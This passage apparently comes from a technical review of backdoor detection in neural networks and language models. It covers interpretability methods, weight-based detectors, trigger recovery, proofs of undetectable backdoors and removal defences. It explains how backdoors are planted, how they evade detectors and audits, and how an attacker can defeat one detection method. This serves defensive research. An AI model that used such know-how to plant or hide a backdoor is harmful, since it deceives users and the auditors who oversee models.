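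These autoencoders had learned features for writing in French and German but had lost most of the signal connecting the trigger to those features. A poor reconstruction might also disrupt the switch in other ways. But the successful autoencoders trained with triggers preserved the switch on 82% and 92% of prompts at the same layer, which suggests that the lack of training examples with triggers was at least part of the reason.

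The F1 scores also overstate what an auditor could achieve, because calculating them requires triggered prompts. Without those prompts, the auditor would have tens of thousands of features and no direct way to tell which respond to a trigger. A search for good markers would also miss some features that contribute to the switching. In a later layer, the best French feature from an autoencoder trained without triggers had an F1 of only 0.17, yet removing features there reduced the switching from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German.

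Language switching is a convenient test because software can easily detect it. A backdoor with a subtler effect might be harder to study. Khilar cites an earlier attempt to use sparse autoencoders to find triggers related to the meaning of the text, which worked on toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for one property at a time. It calculates w·x + b from a layer's activity x, and the sign of the result gives the answer. Researchers set w and b by training the probe on labelled examples, so it can only use directions along which the activity varies in those examples.

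Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers. English text gives (−1, 0) and French text gives (1, 0), so a probe trained on both learns the weights 1 and 0. If a trigger changes the activity on an English prompt to (−1, 5), the probe still calculates −1 and classifies the text as English. But a later layer adds the two numbers and gets 4, so the model writes French. The probe misses the change because the second number was always zero in its training data, so training never changed the weight on that number.

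This would explain why the probes in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* classified triggered text as English even though the signal for French was already present. Antoun and colleagues describe the signal as travelling through directions that ordinary language probes do not identify. A probe trained on triggered prompts could learn the weights 0 and 1 and easily detect the signal, but training it requires the trigger.

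A successful probe can also mislead, because it may detect information that the network does not use. If the later layer did not use the second number, a probe with the weights 0 and 1 would still identify every triggered prompt.

### Splitting the weights into components

Autoencoders and probes analyse a network's activity, which changes with every input, whereas the weights that implement a backdoor stay the same. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits up the weights instead. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and looks for components, which are lists of the same length that must add up to the original. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. A component can contain a small part of many weights, so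 it could in principle capture a distributed cause that no single neuron reveals.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains that the older method uses gradients to estimate how important each component is for an input, keeps only the k most important ones, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. If an output depended slightly on each of 10,000 components, a small k would lose most of it. Training can avoid this by merging the small contributions into one component, but only for behaviour that occurs on the training inputs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* has the same aims, but instead of selecting a fixed number of components, it estimates how far each one can be reduced on a given input and tests this by reducing the components by random amounts.

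Both methods recovered known mechanisms in toy networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a successor and applied it to a complete language model, although a small one with 67 million weights. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ + Δ

where every uᵢvᵢᵀ is a component of rank one and Δ is the remainder. A separate network estimates how important each component is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The remainder always has an importance of 0 by definition.

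Removing all the supposedly unimportant components together can hide errors in these estimates, because the components' effects may cancel. If one component raises a score by 10 and another lowers it by 10, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only the second raises it by 10. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore remove random combinations of these components and use gradients to search for the most damaging combination. They train the decomposition to keep the model's output nearly the same under both kinds of removal.

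This requirement also excludes decompositions that only memorise. A decomposition could have a separate component for every training text, treat each as important on that text alone, and reproduce every output perfectly without revealing anything about the model. But these components would interfere with one another when several were left in place.

The decomposition used about 10,000 components, and an average of 205 were important at any one position. Many components had a recognisable role. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how groups of them close brackets and choose between pronouns such as "his" and "her". They also edited a component that predicts emoticons so that the model tended to end them with the letter o. The method could follow computations spread across several attention heads, the parallel units of the model's attention mechanism. Earlier methods had struggled to separate these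 computations.

These components still left out a noticeable part of what the model does. On new text, the original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 without the remainder, and 2.94 with only the components of nonzero importance at each position. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training computation.

Together, the components rated unimportant for an input could also completely change the output when a search selected the right combination. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero if two models give identical probabilities. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320 steps. If the original model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 40 would mean that the altered model gave that token a probability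 of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The search changed the weights, not the input, so its success does not mean that the model has a backdoor. Bushnaq and colleagues would like their decomposition to be more robust, but they do not think it should withstand every such search. They think the parts it ignores matter only in extremely rare cases, and that omitting them is worthwhile because it makes the description much shorter. Leaving them out is reasonable for understanding a model's usual behaviour, but less helpful for finding behaviour that an attacker has designed to be rare.

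Bushnaq and colleagues count a component as in use only if its average importance is more than one in a million, which can exclude components that rarely matter. A component with an importance of 1 at one position in ten million and 0 everywhere else would fall below this limit, however strongly it affected the output at that position. They studied ordinary language abilities, not planted behaviour, so it is unclear whether their method would give a backdoor its own component.

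### Classifying whole models

A detector can also classify a model as clean or poisoned without giving an explanation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes several such detectors. One calculates summary statistics for each layer, such as the mean and the largest of its weights and how strongly the layer amplifies its main directions. A classifier then learns which values are suspicious from models labelled as clean or poisoned. Another detector subtracts the weights of a reference model and gives a selection of the differences directly to a linear classifier.

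The table gives their ROC-AUC scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, for four rounds of the programme.

| Task of the inspected models | Summary statistics | Linear classifier | Best other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in pictures | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

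Both detectors worked well in three of the rounds, but the linear classifier was hardly better than guessing on the object-detection models. The best result from another method shows that those poisoned models could be detected. Performance also varied among rounds on models that recognise malicious software, where the summary-statistics detector scored 0.99 in two rounds and only 0.72 in a third.

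Subtracting a reference model's weights raised the linear classifier's score from 0.90 to 0.97 on the question-answering models, but made no difference in some other rounds. Subtraction only makes sense if the two models' neurons correspond. Swapping h₁ and h₂ in the two-pixel network, along with their weights, changes the order of the weights but none of the network's scores. Models fine-tuned from the same original usually keep their neurons in the same order, but models trained from different random starting weights do not.

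One remedy is to sort the weights in each layer by value before classifying them. For digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For one type of image classifier, in a round where models typically started from pre-trained weights, sorting lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80, presumably because sorting discards each weight's position.

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models for which reference sets are available, and is much less effective on large, complex ones. In one comparison with the same dataset and type of trigger, detection became less accurate as the models grew. Their explanation is that many subtle changes in a large model can add up to a strong backdoor, whereas a small model requires larger changes to individual weights. They warn that the trend could partly have other causes. Larger models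 yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, and models of different sizes often differ in design.

Suppose a backdoor raises a score by 10 through weights whose inputs are all 1 when the trigger is present, and ordinary fine-tuning moves each weight up or down at random by about 0.001. If the backdoor uses 1,000 weights, each has to change by 0.01, ten times as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. If it uses 100,000 weights, each changes by only 0.0001, a tenth as much as in ordinary fine-tuning, and no single weight looks unusual. But the 100,000 changes add up to 10 for the backdoor and only about 0.3 for ordinary fine-tuning, so someone who knows which changes to add up can easily detect the backdoor. In a real model, they would also need to know which changes to add and which to subtract.

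False alarms were a problem too. In most of the TrojAI rounds that Reese and colleagues analysed, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors, which included methods other than weight analysis. In some rounds, the wrongly flagged models had received stronger adversarial training than the other clean models. Reese and colleagues suspect that some clean models have natural weaknesses that resemble backdoors, but they did not establish that the wrongly flagged models do.

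### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method finds out which changes to add up by trying every token in the vocabulary. For each token k, it measures how differently a layer of the suspect model would respond to that token because of fine-tuning:

σ(k) = average over matrices of ‖D·x(k)‖

Here D is the suspect model's weight matrix minus the same matrix in a trusted, clean fine-tune of the same original model. The vector x(k) is the input to that matrix when the text ends with token k. If fine-tuning has trained the layer to respond to a token, many small changes in D add up when D multiplies x(k), and the score is large.

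To obtain x(k), Khilar places the token after each of five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year", runs the original model rather than the suspect one, and averages the results. The method examines only five early layers, and within them only the matrices that carry activity into the attention mechanism and the layer's other neurons.

The raw scores are of little use, because every fine-tune of a model tends to change its response to the same tokens. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their scores had a correlation of 0.78, although neither contained a backdoor. The method therefore standardises each token's score:

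z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score over pairs of clean fine-tunes. If a common token scores 50 and its clean scores average 48 with a standard deviation of 4, z is only 0.5. A trigger token that scores 12, with a clean average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, has a z of 9. The common token has the higher raw score, but only the trigger token is unusual for this particular model. In three cases that Khilar tested both ways, the standardised score identified a trigger token each time and the raw score never did.

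The method takes each token's highest z across all the places it examines, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the token with the highest value. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then test likely phrases containing that word.

In the main test, the top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had fixed the method's scoring rule before creating these triggers. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which shared a word with the trigger but came with honest answers, so a method that only noticed unusual opening phrases would often have returned a word from a decoy. However, the 14 models contained only six different trigger phrases, so the result is less broad than it might seem. Khilar trained eight models from SmolLM2-360M with four of the phrases and six from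 GPT-2-medium with the other two.

All of Khilar's experiments used one artificial task and one planted behaviour. The trigger was in an eighth of the training examples, making it far more common than in some successful poisoning attacks. The study is a single-author preprint, and its main results come from models with at most 0.5 billion weights. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, Khilar calculated only the raw scores, which ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.65 when the models grew from 1.5 to 7 billion weights. An attacker who knows how Khilar's method works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

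### A readable trace and an understood mechanism

Finding the trigger in certain weights does not show that those weights produce the backdoor. Khilar erased the changes the method relies on by resetting every weight it examines to its value in the original model, but the attack success rate was still 0.97.

Many other changed weights remained, because the method skips every second early layer and some of the matrices in the layers it examines. The backdoor also didn't need any particular block of four layers. To remove it, Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. If several groups of layers can each carry enough of the signal, the trigger may be readable in one group even though the backdoor works without that group.

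The trace can also outlast the backdoor. After Khilar retrained the early layers of one poisoned model on clean data, the trigger no longer had any effect, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. A high score is therefore evidence that fine-tuning once taught the model something special about a token, but the auditor has to run the model to see whether the token still has any effect.

Someone who understood the mechanism could say which parts detect the trigger, which carry the signal and which produce the output, and could predict the effect of removing each one. Antoun and colleagues came closer than Khilar, since removing their features from the residual stream suppressed the language switch. But they already knew the trigger and could build on earlier studies of the path its signal takes. Khilar started without the trigger and recovered part of it, but did not find out how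 the backdoor works.

A defender may not need to know which weights produce the backdoor. In six models, Khilar deleted the recovered token from the prompts, and the average attack success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.05. Editing the early layers to suppress their response to that token reduced the rate to 0.10. In a larger set of models, another round of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data barely helped, leaving the rate at 0.99. The edit probably worked better than the reset because it also blocked the original model's existing response to the token, whereas the reset only reversed changes made in fine-tuning. In the example with the phrase neuron, the error likewise depended on a weight that the attacker had never changed.

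### What comparison with the original adds

Fine-tuning often changes a model's weights very little, typically by about 0.1% of their norm for the clean fine-tunes in Khilar's experiments. Anyone who examines only the finished model has to find the attacker's changes among weights about a thousand times larger, while subtracting the original weights leaves only the changes. If a supplier claims to have passed on an exact copy, any difference disproves the claim.

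For a model that somebody has openly fine-tuned, a difference proves nothing, because honest training can change every weight. Khilar therefore subtracts a clean fine-tune. If W₀ stands for the original weights, Wₛ for the suspect's and W꜀ for those of the clean fine-tune, then

(Wₛ − W₀) − (W꜀ − W₀) = Wₛ − W꜀

so the original cancels, along with any changes that both fine-tunes share. The other clean fine-tunes show how much variation to expect in what is left. Khilar used five of them plus the one for subtraction, and they did not have to come from the same task as the suspect.

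The models had to come from similar training. In a simpler test of whether a model had a backdoor at all, Khilar's method wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained with a quarter of the usual step size, so their weights had changed by an unusual amount. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected all the backdoored models in that test.

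Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original also requires an original that the auditor can trust. If an attacker poisoned the data used before fine-tuning, the original already contains the backdoor. Subtracting the original's weights from the fine-tuned model's then hides any part of the backdoor that fine-tuning left unchanged.

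## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Each detector described so far has weaknesses that a better one might avoid. A proof of undetectability would rule out every better detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) precisely defined what such a proof has to show and gave the first constructions that meet the definitions.

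### A game between a planter and an examiner

The definitions describe a game. A planter flips a coin and either trains a model honestly or plants a backdoor in it. The backdoor comes with a secret key, which lets its holder turn any input into a very similar one that gets a different output. An examiner receives the model and guesses which of the two the planter did. Since blind guessing is right half the time, the examiner's success is measured by

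advantage = |2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1|

An examiner who is right 55% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. The backdoor is undetectable if no permitted examiner has an advantage noticeably above zero.

A black-box examiner can only query the model, while a white-box examiner can also read all its weights. Undetectability is computational if it holds against every efficient examiner, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. It is statistical if it holds even against examiners with unlimited time. The largest advantage such an examiner can have is the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible models. If honest training produces each of two models half the time and the planter produces them 60% and 40% of the time, the distance is 0.1.

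In this game, white-box undetectability is possible only if honest training is random. If honest training always produced the same weights, an examiner could repeat it and notice any difference in a backdoored model's weights. Every white-box theorem must therefore specify a random distribution of clean weights, and its practical relevance depends on whether real models' weights come from a similar distribution.

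### A pattern that only its author can see

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons with 10,000 incoming weights each. Without a backdoor, each neuron's weights are drawn from the normal distribution N(0, I), so they are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. To plant a backdoor, an attacker draws them from N(0, I + θvvᵀ) instead, where v is a secret direction of length 1 with only k nonzero entries. The weights still look random, but their variance along v is 1 + θ instead of 1. If θ is 0.5 and v has 25 nonzero entries of 0.2, this typically changes 25 of each neuron's weights by about 0.14, a small fraction of their ordinary size.

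Someone who knows v can multiply each neuron's weights by the matching entries of v and add up the products. Across the 1,000 neurons, the variance of these sums is about 1.5 instead of 1. Chance typically shifts the measured variance by only about 0.045, so the pattern is obvious.

Someone who does not know v could calculate the variance at each of the 10,000 positions separately, but this would not reveal the 25 positions that matter. The variance at those positions averages 1.02, and the largest chance deviation among the 10,000 positions is about 0.17. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the samples vary most, also fails. With so few samples in so many dimensions, some direction has a variance of about 17 by chance alone. Trying every possible set of 25 positions would mean checking about 6 × 10⁷⁴ sets.

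With t samples of d numbers each, the largest chance deviation in variance at any position is about 2√(ln d / t), and the pattern raises the variance at its own positions by θ/k. The simple test of each position would therefore detect a stronger pattern, with θ above roughly 2k√(ln d / t), which is about 5 in this example. The sparse PCA assumption is that no efficient test does much better. More exactly, if k is at most about √d and θ is far below k√(log d / t), every efficient examiner's advantage tends to zero as d grows.

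This assumption is unproven, but it follows from the planted clique conjecture, which is also unproven. The conjecture concerns a random network of acquaintances in which someone may have hidden a group of people who all know each other. It is that no efficient algorithm can tell whether the group is there if its size is well below the square root of the number of people in the network.

### Networks with one random hidden layer

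The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to every training method and assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a possible digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. People without the key cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored and original models give different outputs. Seeing triggered inputs does not help them make a new one, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

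An examiner who reads the weights may well discover that the model contains a signature check, and therefore a backdoor, but reading them does not help the examiner find an input that triggers it.

The white-box theorem covers a much smaller class of models, which use random Fourier features. Such a model has one hidden layer with random weights that training never changes, and training sets only the weights wᵢ that combine the neurons' outputs:

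score = Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The list gᵢ holds the random weights of neuron i, and bᵢ is a random constant. For any data distribution, a planter can backdoor this model so that no efficient examiner can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for ReLU networks with one random hidden layer, which assumes that sparse PCA is hard to solve.

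In both versions, the planter follows the prescribed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that the training ran correctly would therefore not protect a customer unless it also covered where the random numbers came from.

The theorem also implies that if a training method of this kind always produced classifiers without adversarial examples, a planter could produce a classifier in which every input has one, and no efficient examiner could distinguish it from the robust classifiers. Inspection alone could then not certify that a classifier trained by somebody else is robust.

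Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box construction a proof of concept. Practical networks usually start with random weights, but all of those weights are then trained, and the proof does not show that the backdoor would survive that training. The backdoor is also easy to copy. Its key is one fixed change that works on every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find the key by subtracting one from the other.

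Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the construction with ordinary scientific software, which shows that it does not need specialised cryptographic tools. They ran statistical tests on the weights and outputs and found no evidence of a difference from clean models. This result adds little support for undetectability, which is a claim about all efficient tests. They did not try to reproduce the argument from lattice problems.

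### Whether the key is worth having

A backdoor is of little use if an attacker could do as well without it. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) measure this with backdoor strength, which compares what an attacker can achieve with the backdoor's key to what the best efficient attacker can achieve without it. They report that the random-Fourier-features backdoor has a strength below one, so an attacker without the key can do better than one with it.

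A rough calculation makes this plausible. If an input changes by a list Δ, then gᵢ·x typically changes by about the norm of Δ. A change in any direction with a norm of 0.5 is therefore enough to move a typical cosine by half a turn. This scrambles nearly all the features, so an attacker who tries a few such changes has a good chance of flipping the label. In Collins and colleagues' implementation, the key has a norm of 2√s, where s is the number of input components it alters. A key that alters 25 components has a norm of 10, which is 20 times the 0.5 needed for a change in a random direction.

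Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their key requires a far smaller change to the input than natural adversarial examples do. They put the natural change at about √d for inputs with d components, based on a general result that almost every input lies within about √d of some class boundary. That distance is an upper limit, so the boundary in a particular network may be much closer. In the random ReLU networks that Bubeck and colleagues studied, where inputs have a norm of √d, a step of constant length was enough to produce an adversarial example.

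The key still has one advantage that a comparison of sizes leaves out. Its holder can reliably flip the label on any input without querying the model or calculating anything new.

### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks of any depth, under the assumption that honest developers obfuscate their models. Obfuscation rewrites a program to make its code very hard to understand without changing its behavior. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

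This guarantee does not cover backdoors directly, because a backdoored model and a clean one behave differently on triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues had warned that it was too weak to give white-box undetectability by itself. Kalavasis and colleagues combine it with one-way functions and prove that an attacker can backdoor any training method that ends with their obfuscation step. Unlike the 2022 white-box backdoors, this backdoor is non-replicable. A further result covers language models, but it also assumes a way of hiding messages in ordinary text.

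The obfuscation in the theorem first converts the network into a circuit of logical operations, and it is far too slow for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Developers have reasons to hide how their models work, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data, but honest suppliers do not currently deliver models in this form. The obfuscation alone would therefore give a customer good reason to be suspicious.

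### Pretrained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) claims the first provably undetectable backdoor for practical networks. The attack, Sparse Backdoor, changes only the fully connected layers at the end of a trained image classifier. It adds Gaussian noise and a pattern along a secret sparse direction to some of the weights in those layers. The theorem states that distinguishing this model from one with only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA, even for an examiner who has all the weights. The proof also allows the examiner to know the original weights.

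A finished classifier has one fixed set of weights, so there is no natural distribution of clean models to compare it with. Choudhary and colleagues create such a distribution by adding the noise alone. They argue that this noise is too weak to change the classifier's labels, so any sound detector must accept the noisy model as clean. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that adding the noise produces a model that would not occur naturally.

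The objection matters in practice because, if the original is public, a model repository could reject any supposed copy that contains unexplained noise. Under Choudhary and colleagues' definition, this would be a false alarm whenever the noise was harmless. But suppliers have no ordinary reason to add such noise, so the rule would reject few legitimate copies. The theorem does not exclude this defence, because both of the models it compares contain the noise. The defence fails if the attacker trained the classifier and never released the original.

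The noisy model behaves much like the original. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, its accuracy was at most 0.24 percentage points lower, and the two models gave the same label to between 97.17% and 99.97% of test images. However, the argument requires the two models to give the same label to every input.

The backdoored models were less similar. Choudhary and colleagues summarise the loss of accuracy as 1.5 to 8.5 points, but their detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1. For ResNet-18 on photographs of house numbers, accuracy averaged 94.3% for the noisy clean models (standard deviation 0.3) and 85.2% for the backdoored ones (standard deviation 5.2). An examiner could flag every model below 93% as backdoored. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, this rule would catch about nine in ten backdoored models and almost never flag a clean one, which is an advantage of about 0.9.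 Measuring accuracy is efficient, so these models are not undetectable in the theorem's sense. The rule would work less well on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, where the averages were 97.5% and 97.3%.

The theorem and the experiments can both be correct, because the planted patterns were much stronger than the theorem allows. In ResNet-18, the changed layer has 512 inputs, and the attack altered the weights of ten output neurons. For the theorem to apply, the ratio θ/k must be well below √(ln 512 / 10), or about 0.8. In the experiments, the ratio was between 419 and 1,164.

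Choudhary and colleagues note that this ratio does not grow systematically with layer width and call this compatible with the theorem, which concerns ever wider layers. But the tested networks are still outside the range that the theorem covers. With a ratio of 419 and k = 22, θ is about 9,200. If the noise has a variance of 1 per weight, it adds about 512 to the squared length of each neuron's weight change, while the pattern adds about 9,200 on average. An examiner with the original weights could subtract them and find the direction with ordinary PCA.

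The proof also treats the altered neurons as independent samples, although the attack makes them dependent by giving the largest random coefficient to the target class. Choudhary and colleagues reply that this ordering doesn't help anyone who doesn't know the secret direction. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the sparse PCA assumption, which is about independent samples.

Even where the theorem applies, its guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic standard, which requires an examiner's advantage to shrink faster than any fixed inverse power of the problem size. The theorem shows that the advantage tends to zero but not how fast, so it gives no figure for a layer with 512 inputs. Eggen and colleagues note the same limitation in the 2022 result for ReLU networks.

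Choudhary and colleagues also tested three existing detectors, which had an average advantage of 0.12. The highest advantage was 0.50, including for ResNet-18 on images of house numbers, where accuracy alone would have given a higher advantage. All three detectors try to reconstruct a trigger, so their failure does not show that a test designed to find a sparse pattern in the weights would also fail.

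The attack success rate averaged between 60.8% and 99.6%. The same triggers averaged at most 28.6% on the clean classifiers, so the weight changes clearly contributed. But the triggers were optimised for the backdoored classifiers, so this comparison doesn't show how much an attacker gains from the backdoor. Measuring that would require a comparison with triggers of the same size optimised against the clean classifiers.

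Eggen and colleagues plant a backdoor without artificial noise by strengthening a direction that a trained network already uses to separate two classes. To detect it, an examiner would have to distinguish two unknown distributions of trained weights. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this is intractable in practice. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conclude that all trained networks contain such directions and that an attacker only has to identify them. If they are right, the backdoor comes partly from an ordinary weakness of the network and less from the attacker's changes.

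### Undetectable even with unlimited time

The results described so far would all fail against an examiner with unlimited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues remove this limitation for a class of deep networks, but their backdoor produces a different kind of adversarial example. It lets an attacker find two dissimilar inputs to which the network gives almost the same output, rather than the usual pair of similar inputs with different outputs. The attacker could then make a system treat two things as the same when it should tell them apart.

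Such pairs exist because the first layer compresses its input. If a neuron has 50 random weights of typical size 1, there are about 10¹⁵ ways to give each weight a plus or minus sign and add them up. Most of the totals lie within about 15 of zero, and with so many in that range, the closest to zero is typically about 10⁻¹⁴ away. Changing each input component by +1 or −1, according to the signs that give this total, has practically no effect on the neuron. In a layer with many neurons, the same change has to cancel out in all of them, which is still possible if the input has far more components than the layer has neurons.

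A planter can choose the signs first and then draw weights that fit them. An outsider has to start from the weights and search for signs that fit. If lattice problems are hard, no efficient method can find signs for a large layer that fit nearly as well as the planter's. Honestly drawn weights also have combinations of signs that fit this well, so the planted one does not stand out even if an examiner with unlimited time lists them all. The planter hardly changes the model and gains only the knowledge of where one of its weaknesses lies.

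For inputs with n components and a first layer with m neurons, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For these networks, Bogdanov and colleagues define backdoor strength as

strength = (smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output difference with the key)

The backdoor's strength is provably at least about 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), where n is the number of input components, m is the number of neurons, and β measures how much the later layers can distort distances. With 10,000 input components and 100 neurons, this lower bound is about 10²⁷/β. The statistical distance between networks with and without the backdoor is then about 0.1, so even an examiner with unlimited time would be right about whether a network has the backdoor at most about 55% of the time. The proof of statistical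 undetectability needs no unproven assumption, but the bound on strength does, because it depends on what outsiders cannot compute.

The theorem requires three things of the network:

- Its first layer consists of random bell-curve weights that training never changes.
- Its later layers never shrink or stretch distances by too much.
- Its inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

Digital images easily meet the last condition. Engineers use random compression for some tasks, but they train the first layers of standard image classifiers and language models, and changing those weights would generally disturb the planted cancellation.

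The condition on the later layers also excludes ordinary ReLU networks. A ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into zero, so it can make different inputs identical without any backdoor. An outsider could look for these collisions, and the key might give no advantage. The same problem arises with a classifier that outputs only a label, since very many images share each label. The result is more relevant to networks whose outputs are used to compare inputs, such as those that decide whether two photographs show the same person.

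Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use. A developer could keep the key as proof that they trained the model, and anyone could check the proof by running the model on two inputs.

### Backdoors that training can install

Most of these theorems concern an attacker who chooses the weights or random numbers directly. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that data poisoning could produce white-box undetectable backdoors, because earlier defences had found traces of poisoned data.

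*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a game in which the attacker's strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. With unlimited computing time, recognising the trigger is exactly as hard as learning the kind of function the model computes.

One half of this result follows from a simple defense, in which the defender runs the suspect model on many random inputs and trains a new model on its answers. The backdoor affects so few inputs that these answers almost certainly contain no trace of it. The defender then compares the two models' answers on each new input, and a disagreement suggests a trigger. This works because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose it would pick an input that the new model already gets wrong.

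Khilar cites a formula for the defender's best possible confidence:

confidence ≈ max(½, 1 − c · VC · ε)

Here ε is the share of inputs on which the backdoored function may differ from the clean one, and c is a constant. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures the flexibility of a class of functions as the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. If c is 1, VC is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the confidence is 99.9%. But the VC dimension of neural networks tends to grow with the number of weights. If it were a billion, with the same c and ε, the confidence would be one half, no better than guessing, so this result offers little reassurance about large models.

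*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* proves that, when computing time is limited, defence is strictly easier than learning for some classes of functions but impossible for classes rich enough to contain obfuscated programs. Large neural networks can imitate any circuit of moderate size, so they probably form such a class. This does not mean that ordinary training would ever produce an obfuscated network.

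Khilar also reports an argument by Kaneko about data poisoning. Poisoning installs a backdoor only if the network learns to recognise the trigger from examples, so it cannot install a trigger that no learner could learn this way. Kaneko argues that someone with the weights can reconstruct the triggers that training can install. On this view, an attacker who controls only the data cannot install the backdoors that are hardest to detect.

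The second half of the argument needs more care, because the attacker has triggered examples to learn from and the defender has only the weights. Khilar's recovery of trigger tokens from fine-tuned models is consistent with this half. In eight models, the attacker evaded the method by penalising its measure during training, but a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the places examined in each model, so training had not erased the trace. Kaneko's argument does not apply to attackers who edit weights directly, as Hong and colleagues did to make their handcrafted backdoors.

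### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor might still disable it or prevent it from being planted. A customer who specifies the training algorithm and data can also supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the provider used them. This would block the white-box backdoors of 2022. But such proofs require much more computation than the training, and they do not help a customer who relies on the provider to design the training.

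Fine-tuning on clean data is easier but does not reliably remove backdoors. After Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored classifiers for 20 rounds, the attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on house numbers but stayed above 99% for two of the three networks on CIFAR-10.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a planter can make a backdoor impossible to remove by gradient descent. For any network, there is another of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but never changes under gradient descent, whatever loss the customer uses. This network is so redundant that changing any single weight has no effect on its outputs, so every gradient is zero. However, a customer would soon notice that fine-tuning had no effect, and the theorem does not rule out removing the backdoor by changing many weights at once.

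Changing the input can defend against a backdoor even if the weights stay the same. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's outputs. If the noise is much larger than the change made by the trigger, the noisy copies look nearly the same with and without the trigger, so the averages are close. The correct answers must also vary smoothly with the input, or the noise will make the averages inaccurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

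Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on defences that do not depend on detection, and cite *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a later paper by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them. A simple case shows how known structure in the correct answers can help. Suppose that the correct output is always a weighted sum of the input's components and that a model computes it correctly on all but one in a million random inputs. To get the answer for an input x, the defender picks a random input r and calculates

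f(x + r) − f(r)

For a weighted sum, this equals f(x). If r varies so widely that x + r also looks like an ordinary random input, each of the two queries has only about a one in a million chance of getting a wrong answer. This holds even if x contains the trigger, because the defender never runs the model on x itself. The method requires a known rule that links the correct answers for different inputs, and nobody has such a rule for recognising photographs or writing text.
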